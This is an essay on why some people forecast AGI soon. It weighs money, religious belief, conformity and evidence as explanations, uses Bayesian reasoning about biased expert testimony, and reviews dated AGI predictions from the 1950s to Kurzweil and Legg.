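# Why some people expect AGI soon: evidence, money, faith and the reliability of their forecasts

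## What is claimed about people who expect AGI soon, and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people do. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually given as the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. A timeline is short if that year is within about ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that some heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

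Many people who expect AGI soon build AI systems for a living, and they say they are following the evidence. Their critics suspect other causes. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) writes of a "cult of AI" and points out that the rocket and AI company SpaceX built much of its pitch to investors on the claim that AGI is close. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, but Solnit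 (2026) reports in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people suggested it was.

### Near, dangerous and desirable

Coxon's warning and the replies to it mix three beliefs: that AGI is near, that it is dangerous, and that it is desirable. A person can hold any of them without the others. An investor who accepts the SpaceX pitch thinks AGI is near and desirable, but may not consider whether it is dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for danger that does not depend on AGI arriving soon. Someone else might want AGI but not expect it for three hundred years.

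Critics often treat the three as if they go together. The believers Maréchal describes expect sentient, all-knowing beings, hope to upload their own minds, and think it a moral duty to build such beings as fast as possible. Some people surely do believe all of that. But a forecaster who says AI will do most office work by 2032 has made no claim about sentience or uploading, so ridiculing those ideas doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. An essay in the British magazine Prospect argues that the line between AI's "boosters" and its "doomers" is less clear than it looks, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Both groups do proclaim this, but they still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

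The same essay objects that AGI is defined by whatever skills engineers can measure and companies can sell, which leaves out empathy. This is a partly fair complaint about the word "general". But the narrower definition makes forecasts easier to judge, because outsiders can check whether a machine does a given kind of work but would struggle to check whether it has wisdom.

A person's estimate of the danger from AI reveals little about how soon they expect AGI. Evan Hubinger, also a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, called that estimate "not unreasonable". Even if only AGI could wipe out humanity, people with very different timelines could give similar estimates. Someone who thinks AGI has a 12% chance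 of arriving within the decade, and an 85% chance of being fatal if it does, would put the danger at about 10%. So would someone who thinks AGI has a 95% chance of arriving within the decade and an 11% chance of being fatal if it does.

A resignation in protest at the danger is similarly limited. It is decent evidence that the person's fear is sincere, but it is evidence of when they expect AGI only to the extent that someone who thought AGI was fifty years away would have had less reason to leave this year.

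### Four explanations and their predictions

The most familiar charge is that people who predict AGI soon have a financial interest in doing so. Their salaries, company shares and research grants are worth more if other people think AGI is close. The cynical version is that insiders say what they do not believe, and the milder version is that they have come to believe what benefits them financially. Prospect leans towards the milder version, arguing that the companies cultivated a myth of genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Coxon says that executives sound calmer about danger in the press than in private, which is evidence against the cynical version, at least on that subject.

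Another explanation is eschatological belief, the belief in a coming end or transformation of the world. *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, an article in the German newspaper taz, finds such a belief in talk of superintelligence, which it says offers both salvation and a punishing god. The article also dismisses most forecasts of doom as marketing. This fits poorly with the charge of religious belief, since a marketer need not believe the message.

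A third account is that people conform to the forecasts of their colleagues and friends. The believers themselves say they are responding to evidence of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing.

Each explanation has consequences that an outsider can look for.

| Explanation | Who should believe | When they should come to believe | What they should do when a forecast fails |
|---|---|---|---|
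| Economic dependence | People whose income or funding rises with belief in AGI; few others | After they acquire the stake | Keep the claim and move the date while the money lasts; lose interest when the stake ends |
| Eschatological belief | People drawn to ideas of a final transformation, whatever they earn | Before the technical results, or without regard to them | Keep the core belief, reinterpret the failure, set a new date with undiminished confidence |
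| Conformity | Members of a close circle; outsiders with equal knowledge should differ | After joining, and in step with respected members | Wait for the group, then move with it |
| Response to evidence | People who know the systems well, including some with no stake and some who wish it were false | After particular results, with later dates when progress disappoints | Revise by an amount that fits the miss, and trust the failed method less |

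Employees of AI companies may well expect AGI sooner than other people do, but that does little to show why, because it fits all four explanations. The same people own shares in the companies, spend time together and have the closest view of the systems. The cause is even harder to identify because of a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who enters a group rather than from what happens to them inside it. Someone who decided in 2015 that AGI was near had a good reason to go and work on it, and now looks as if the pay led to the belief, although the belief came first. Comparing when people formed the belief with when they took the job helps, but a belief that came before the job could still have come from faith or from friends.

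Setting a new date after missing one is also weak evidence, since preachers and weather forecasters both revise predictions that fail. It is more telling if a forecaster's dates move both earlier and later, and if the forecaster said beforehand what would change them.

Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. None of the four explanations, in its simplest form, accounts for this well. Neither a shared employer nor shared facts are therefore enough to determine what someone believes. An employer could still influence those beliefs, since pay could make everyone's forecast five years earlier without changing the differences among colleagues.

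The same tests apply to people who expect AGI late or never. A professor who made a career of explaining what neural networks cannot do has a stake in their limits, and colleagues in a university department can press each other to be sceptical as strongly as colleagues at a start-up press each other to be enthusiastic. A sceptic who decides after each AI success that the task never required intelligence is handling a failed forecast no better than a believer who postpones the predicted date.

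### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if a critic proved one of these stories, and a researcher did expect AGI soon because of a salary, it would not follow that AGI is far away. Rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, explains that the origin of a claim may be irrelevant to its truth.

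In many ordinary cases, where a belief comes from is relevant to whether we should accept it. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. A person who cannot work out the best move can still trust the computer's choice because of how the computer arrived at it. The philosopher Klement holds that reasoning from origins can be sound or fallacious whether it supports a belief or discredits one, but that it succeeds far more often in support. We have a reason to accept a claim if its source is reliable, but learning that the source is unreliable usually leaves the question open.

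White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, describes a man who believes that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Hypnosis could cause the same belief without being a reason for it. A job at an AI company is a harder case because it may give a researcher access to unreleased systems, which is evidence about AGI, but it also comes with a salary that could influence the researcher's beliefs without being evidence.

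Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, offers a way to tell when the second kind of cause should worry someone. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he might hold his view because he had studied at Oxford.

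Everyone's beliefs are shaped by some irrelevant influence, so the presence of one is not enough to discredit a belief. Vavova uses a thought experiment to distinguish possible error from probable error. Subjects watch a short video, read data on whether pets help elderly patients, and become convinced that they do. They later receive an email saying that hidden cues in the video primed half of them toward one reading of the data, and that all of the primed subjects came to believe what the experimenters intended. The experimenters will not disclose who was primed. A subject who replies "but pets do help, so luckily I was in the other half" is reasoning badly, because the priming has called that judgement into doubt. The experimenter may also have been primed at some point, but has no particular reason to think so and need not worry.

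Vavova concludes from this that people must revise their confidence in a claim, as far as they can, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means independent of the disputed claim and of the arguments and evidence for it. The rule does not require people to prove their own reliability first. White distrusts demands for such proof because nobody could fully meet them and they lead to doubt about everything. Vavova agrees that such a demand is too strong, and requires revision only when there is positive reason to suspect an error.

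Applied to AGI, the rule requires something of both sides. A researcher accused of expecting AGI soon because of money cannot answer that the capability charts are compelling, because the accusation is that money has distorted how the researcher reads them. A proper answer would be the researcher's record on earlier forecasts, or the views of equally informed people who have nothing to gain. The critic has to show that error is probable. Pointing out that the researcher owns shares shows that bias is possible, but evidence that owning shares shifts people's forecasts would be stronger. Researchers were also not randomly assigned to AI companies or universities, so a difference between the two groups is harder to interpret than the difference between Vavova's subjects.

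Cohen's own case depends on whether the two schools were equally good places to learn the truth. He thought they were, so the split between them suggested that something other than truth was influencing people's beliefs, possibly including his own. If one school had been better, its graduates could have kept more of their confidence. The parallel question for AGI is whether company researchers know more than academics or only hear the same optimism more often. The answer may differ by topic, since an insider could know a great deal about next year's model and very little about how quickly hospitals will adopt it.

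According to Vavova, White holds that learning about irrelevant influences on our beliefs is unsettling only because it draws attention to disagreement among capable people. If so, the story about salaries gives no reason for doubt beyond the fact that informed people give very different dates. Vavova replies that a population brainwashed by a dictator would have reason to doubt its beliefs even if nobody dissented. Her reply seems right, and it matters here because everyone in a field could share the same bias and agree.

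Many real cases will be less clear-cut than her experiment, where the odds are known to be one half. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls some of these "gray cases", in which learning about the influence gives someone good reason to worry about the belief but not to give it up. The reasonable response to a gray case is to check the belief.

### How much a biased witness is worth

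Bayes' rule puts a size on the discount. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and a new piece of evidence changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks it 20% likely that AGI will arrive soon, which makes the odds 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An expert with nothing to gain then says that it will. If the expert would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Multiplying the listener's odds by this ratio gives new odds of 1.125, which is a probability of 1.125/2.125, or about 53%.

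Now suppose that the expert holds shares in an AI company, and would say "soon" with probability 0.9 if AGI were coming soon and 0.6 if it were not. The ratio drops to 1.5, the odds become 0.375, and the listener's probability becomes about 27%. Biased testimony is weaker evidence, but it is still evidence, and this conclusion does not depend on the invented numbers used here.

The testimony counts for nothing only if the expert would be equally likely to say "soon" whether or not AGI is coming soon. The ratio would then be 1, and the listener would stay at 20%. A full debunking explanation, if correct, shows that the expert would hold the belief whether or not it is true. This would bring the listener back to 20%, but a critic would need separate evidence that AGI is far away to bring the estimate lower.

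The interested expert's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against their interest. On the same numbers, this expert says "not soon" with probability 0.1 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it is not, so hearing "not soon" lowers the listener's estimate that AGI is near from 20% to about 6%. Statements by interested sceptics should be discounted too. If a sceptic would say "not soon" with probability 0.9 when AGI is not near and 0.6 when it is, hearing it lowers the estimate from 20% only to about 14%. The same statement from the disinterested expert would lower it to 3%.

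Additional witnesses add evidence only if they are independent. Three experts with a stake in the matter who reached their views separately would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, bringing the listener to about 46%. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, the listener should stay at the 27% that one expert justifies. Conformity can therefore mislead the public even when every member of the group is honest.

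In these terms, much of the disagreement over insiders' testimony is about the 0.6. Prospect complains that interviewers treat AI researchers with wide-eyed credulity, as if the figure were 0.2. Anyone who dismisses the same researchers as cultists or salesmen is in effect setting it at 0.9. The real value is an empirical question about each person, and it may be quite different for a chief executive raising money than for an engineer who has just given up shares.

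## Dated predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the earliest of those dates passed decades ago without its arrival. Sceptics cite these failures as a reason to discount today's forecasts. However, one of the most famous quotations is probably unreliable, and a well-known statistical study of the predictions contains a serious error.

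### Simon, Minsky and Good

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, told an audience that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He later wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this sentence to 1965, when Simon published *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such quotations to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either year.

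Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. This only partly defends the prediction, because Simon could have thought that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still drive the earth-movers. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. As a claim about what machines could do, the prediction was plainly wrong.

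Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He gave no exact year, but a generation has since passed by any definition.

The most striking prediction attributed to Minsky appears in Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to Muehlhauser's sources, Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation made up. There are other reasons to distrust the article. It gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Darrach also describes watching the robot roll down a corridor, find a platform and push a block off it,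 but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the laboratory was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. That account is also uncertain, because the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981.

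The mathematician I. J. Good is a more useful case because he revised his date in print. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Not everyone in computing agreed with these men. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly in expert systems, which did narrow commercial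 jobs such as configuring computer orders. The field as a whole thus became more cautious after the forecasts failed, as it should have, though some of its founders were slow to do so.

### Dates and lifetimes

Critics also complain that people predict dates they can hope to live to see. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the year each predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

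In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly (2007) turned Maes's observation into a law, which he named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The Maes-Garreau law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. If this were true of AGI predictions, it would be good evidence of wishful thinking, since a forecaster's age has no bearing on when anyone will build AGI.

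Kelly's own evidence for the law is weak. He gathered all the predictions he could find of the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI transforms the world, and only half of them, rather than most, fell within the predictor's lifetime. Even that result depended on his assumption that everyone would live to 100, which meant that a thirty-year-old's prediction counted in favour of the law if it was for any date within the next seventy years.

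### What Armstrong and Sotala found

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) ran a larger test in *How We're Predicting AI*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and assembled 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor gave one.

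Vague wording forced him to make judgement calls. The writer Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, for example, announced that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". That could be a range, with its midpoint 15 years ahead, or an end date 30 years ahead. (Either way the date has passed.)

To test the lifetime effect, Armstrong and Sotala took the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12, or 22%, dated AI's arrival to within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that the effect does not hold for AI predictions.

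AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, used another method on an edited version of the same collection. If people placed AI near the end of their own lives, older people would predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of -0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. Because most of the data are the same, this result checks the method more than it provides a second confirmation.

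The two results are evidence against the idea that fear of death drives forecasts of AGI, but they don't rule it out for the people Maes was talking about. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that mind uploading would save the predictor's life fairly directly, while human-level AI would not, so the law could hold for predictions of uploading but not for predictions of human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions clustered roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. The two researchers called the expert cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, but concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and that current predictions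 were indistinguishable from those that had failed.

The comparison with non-experts does not stand. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that it rests on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column labelled "expert authority" recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, so an AI researcher who gave a detailed model could be classed as a "non-expert", and a journalist who relied on what experts had told him could be classed as an "expert". Ray Kurzweil, Brooks and Good each appeared in both groups. The counts of 21 and 13 are accurate, but they do not separate experts from non-experts.

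AI Impacts instead grouped the predictors by field. Armstrong counted the clusters again to account for Grace's correction, this time using a window of 10 to 25 years.

| Group | Median year, predictions since 2000 | Share dated 10–25 years ahead | Share dated over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
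| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, and the last two groups have only six predictions each since 2000. He still thought that every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. But the pattern is much stronger among futurists and people working on AGI than among ordinary AI researchers, a difference missing from the complaint that "the experts" always say twenty years.

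The table's medians don't show who was right either, because the AGI researchers' median date of 2033 is still seven years off. The 95 predictions are also less independent than their number suggests. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of a similar collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

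### Why published dates run early

The 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers has at least three plausible causes, described in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015). People underestimate how long their own projects will take. AGI researchers may know something that others have yet to learn. Optimists are more likely to work on AGI, and Grace finds it hard to believe that this selection effect plays no part. All three would produce similar-looking curves, so the data are not enough to distinguish them.

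AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection bias, which could therefore make AGI researchers' predicted dates up to about two decades too early.

Another selection effect is that people who expect AGI in ten years are more likely to publish a prediction than people who expect it in two hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people who compile predictions can make this bias worse. Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test (hold a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human one) by 2029. The MIRI collection recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor, who had committed himself just as firmly.

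Surveys should have less selection bias than public statements, since they also reach people who would not have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. The median date was 11 years later than in comparable statements in a survey of AI researchers, 23 years later in a survey mostly of people outside AI, and two years earlier in a survey of AGI researchers. Overall, the surveys gave dates about a decade later, though AI Impacts calls the comparison rough. This suggests that the typical informed person would give a somewhat later date than those found in public statements.

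### Always twenty years away

Forecasters can have good reasons to keep pushing back their predicted dates for human-level AI. The old joke that it is twenty years away and always will be implies instead that they are fooling themselves or their audience.

Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The probability that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half when

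n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5

A forecaster who believed this at the start of 2000 would have put a 50% chance on AGI arriving by the middle of 2013. If AGI had not arrived by the start of 2010, the same forecaster, still holding that belief, would have moved the date to the middle of 2023. The date would have slipped ten years in ten years without any mistake in reasoning. But because each year carried a real chance of AGI, a long run of years without it would have surprised the forecaster somewhat.

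This defence has a limit. If the chance of AGI had been 5% every year since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, the probability of seventy years without AGI would be 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%. Someone who had believed the 5% estimate all that time should have begun to doubt it long ago.

A sensible forecaster would be unsure of the annual chance of AGI and would revise the estimate as years passed without it. Suppose the forecaster initially thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 2%. The 50% date, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is then about 13.5 years ahead. After twenty years without AGI, the probability that the 10% figure is right has dropped from a half to about 15%, and the 50% date should be about 27 years ahead. Without other news, a forecaster's date should therefore move later by more than a year for each year that passes. Good's date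 did this, going from 16 years ahead in 1962 to 24 years ahead in 1970. Technical progress is a reason to move the date earlier, so a forecaster who keeps predicting AGI in twenty years could be balancing the two effects or ignoring both.

Confidence that stays the same after failed predictions is a better sign of a problem. If someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years, and makes the same forecast twice more after each one fails, three misses in a row would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance if those probabilities were right. It would also be suspicious if a forecaster's date never moved earlier after an important advance, or if it moved with the forecaster's own age. Finding these patterns requires following the same person over time and knowing how confident they were. Armstrong and Sotala's cluster cannot show them, because it pools dates from many people and most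 of those dates have no probability attached.

### Late forecasts and fixed dates

In recent years, forecasts of human-level AI have mostly moved to earlier dates instead of staying a fixed number of years away. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifted this way over five years, including a 13-year shift between two surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart.

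The shift also means that many well-informed people now think their earlier forecasts were too late. In December 2018, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, said AGI was a long way off. Brooks published an essay in 2019 titled *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AGI was 30 to 50 years away or longer, but no longer did. Caution had been respectable, and researchers who remembered the funding cuts after earlier hype had a professional reason for it.

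These forecasts have not failed in the way Simon's did, since AGI could still be decades away. But the comparison favours them, because a prediction of early AGI fails publicly as soon as its date passes, while "not for fifty years" can be proved wrong only if AGI arrives sooner. Until that happens, a list of failed dates will consist almost entirely of optimists' predictions, however poor the pessimists' judgement was.

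A few forecasters have barely changed their dates. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, according to *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, a post by one of his business partners. The 86% is Kurzweil's own score for his past predictions, and some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In 1999 his date was thirty years away and looked eccentric to many AI researchers. As of October 2026, it is about three years away. That is somewhat earlier than the central estimates in the 2030s that Sarma and colleagues report from prediction markets and computing models, but later than some company heads expect.

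The year in Kurzweil's prediction has changed less than the event. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a far more demanding prediction, that an AI will be able to do everything any human being can do. A machine could pass the Turing test by 2029 and still be many years from doing that.

It is also odd that Kurzweil's date has not moved through a quarter of a century of good and bad news about AI. He could reply that his forecast depends heavily on the growth of computing power, which did continue. But Armstrong and Sotala object that forecasts of this type often fail to show that enough computing power will produce AI without new insights. If human-level AI does arrive close to 2029, some of the credit would also belong to luck, because dozens of people have named dates and at least one was likely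 to be nearly right.

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, has kept to his forecast just as steadily, and he attached probabilities to it. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving it unchanged, with an average date of 2028 for human-level AGI. In a 2023 interview he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is now about two years away. Given those odds, a miss would be only mild evidence against his judgement. Kurzweil gave his date without a probability, so a miss in 2029 would count against him more heavily.

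## The comparison with religious belief in the end of the world

Critics who compare belief in AGI to a religion often cite Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted since 1999 that AGI will arrive in 2029. He partly agrees with them. In the Associated Press report *AI apocalypse?*, Fauria (2025) writes that Kurzweil eventually said yes when asked whether AI is his religion, and that it informs his sense of purpose.

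A belief about AGI can resemble a religious one in content if it promises salvation, threatens doom or sets a date for either. People can also hold it as a dogma, meaning that they would keep it whatever the evidence. Only the way they hold it bears on whether they are being rational. For example, a doctor may tell a patient that she will die by spring unless she takes a certain drug. That warning includes doom, salvation and a date, but it may be based on a correct reading of her scan.

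### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Knox College, worked out the comparison long before ChatGPT. In his article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), which he developed into a book two years later, he identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one to replace it, and expected human beings to be transformed so that they could live there in purified bodies. The Book of Revelation, for example, promises a new heaven and a new earth without death or pain, and Paul tells the Corinthians that the dead will rise imperishable.

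Geraci found the same elements in popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, mainly Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Their alienation is frustration with the body, which limits the mind and then dies. Their new world is a future in which machine intelligence spreads through the universe. Mind uploading takes the place of purified bodies. Both men hold that a person is a pattern in the brain, so a computer that reproduced the pattern would reproduce the person. Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, adds that such believers expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

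In the old texts, God guarantees that the new world will come. Geraci thinks the new texts replace God with a law of progress, according to which computing power must keep growing exponentially until it exceeds human intelligence.

Geraci also argues that Moravec, Kurzweil and their followers borrowed this pattern from Christianity, which had taken it from ancient Judaism. It stayed strong among American Protestants, and in his view it survives even in Americans who have left their churches. He explains this with a theory from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, who proposed that people invented gods as trading partners for goods that no human could supply, such as immortality. Someone who stops trusting the gods still wants those goods and may look for them in technology. Geraci admits that this theory of religion may be "wildly inaccurate", but he thinks it fits the modern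 case perfectly.

The resemblance is hard to deny for the writers he chose. It is less certain that they borrowed from Christianity, because people have also wanted to escape death in places Christianity had not reached. Chinese emperors, for example, swallowed elixirs of immortality. If the wish is that common, Kurzweil could have reached his version without inheriting it from anyone.

Geraci draws no conclusion from this comparison about whether the predictions are true. He writes that he neither supports nor rejects the promise of immortal salvation, in its old form or its new one, and wants only to describe it. During the excitement over ChatGPT in 2023, he wrote that AGI was still far away, but he supported that view by describing how language models work, not by appealing to the history of religion.

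His thesis is also mainly about uploading and immortality, which a person can reject while expecting AGI soon. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, takes the danger of advanced AI seriously enough that he helped organise a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI. But he told Fauria that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

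Geraci has recently added money to his explanation. He told Fauria that twenty years ago the fantasy, "true or not", wasn't generating much money, whereas now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI. If Geraci is right about the timing, money cannot explain why Moravec and Kurzweil came to believe what they did, but it could explain why so many people repeat it now. A critic who uses both the religious and the financial explanation should therefore say which believers each one covers.

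### Older ancestors

Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, traces the religious roots much further back. George Boole, whose algebra of ones and zeros underlies digital computers, had what he called a mystical experience at seventeen. In his algebra, the number one stood for the universe, which he believed was a unity, as a Unitarian. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), named a book after the golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. Labowe-Stoll concludes that AI grew out of a Western wish to escape the body and did not develop primarily as a tool for solving problems.

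An idea's religious origins don't determine whether it is true. Boole's religious beliefs influenced his algebra, for example, but it works equally well for people who don't share them, and every digital computer relies on it.

The essay also shows how easily a writer looking for religion can find it. Labowe-Stoll writes that Alan Turing did not reject the "theological objection" to thinking machines, and quotes his suggestion that their builders would be providing mansions for souls that God creates. But in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing prefaces that reply to the objection with "I am unable to accept any part of this". He was answering theologians in their own terms, with some amusement, so the passage is poor evidence that he shared their hopes.

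### Cult, conspiracy and church

Recent critics have applied the comparison to the whole AI industry. The most literal case is Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the American tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, describes it in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it with a "couple thousand people".

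Epstein's other main example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in which a future superintelligence tortures everyone who failed to help create it. Epstein calls this an AI hell. He thinks people in technology keep reinventing such stories because they are afraid of death and want to feel in control of their fate.

Neither example is strong evidence about the typical AI researcher. Two thousand worshippers is a small group, and Epstein himself reports that LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of the Basilisk. The idea was therefore hardly official doctrine on the forum, though its members may have found it frightening.

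*Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, an opinion article in the Washington Post (Shullenberger, 2026), also focuses on Yudkowsky in its opening. As a teenager, Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". He inspired many of the people who now build AI, but later turned radically against it. Shullenberger compares Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", the part of western New York that saw repeated religious revivals in the early nineteenth century. He argues that the industry has shifted its concern from means to ultimate ends.

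That reversal complicates the comparison. Someone who decides that achieving his life's purpose would be a catastrophe has changed his mind about something very important to him, which dogmatic people rarely do. But he has changed his mind only about whether superintelligence would be good. He still believes an overwhelming event is coming, so a critic can fairly reply that he now expects damnation instead of salvation and has kept the rest of the belief.

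Maréchal is more worried about politics. She uses the acronym TESCREAL, coined by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, for a bundle of seven movements that includes transhumanism (the project of transcending human biology with technology), effective altruism (trying to find the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). She complains that mainstream discussion politely ignores the stranger beliefs of this "AI cult" but treats one of its conclusions, that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, as settled fact. This is a good reason for a politician who picked up the conclusion second-hand to check it, but not a reason to expect it to turn out wrong.

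Maréchal also reports that Elon Musk predicted, at the World Economic Forum in 2026, that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively within five years. If this has not happened by 2031, Musk's response then will be better evidence of whether his belief is cult-like than his vocabulary is now.

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) comes closer to addressing how people hold the belief. Will Douglas Heaven, writing in MIT Technology Review, calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and sees parallels with conspiracy thinking. A typical conspiracy theory is irrational because its believers absorb contrary evidence into it, for example by treating a missing document as proof of a cover-up. A believer in AGI would be reasoning the same way if they took good results as confirmation and bad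 results only as evidence that companies were hiding their best systems. Companies do sometimes hold these back, so the excuse can be true, but someone who uses it after every disappointment has made the belief impossible to test.
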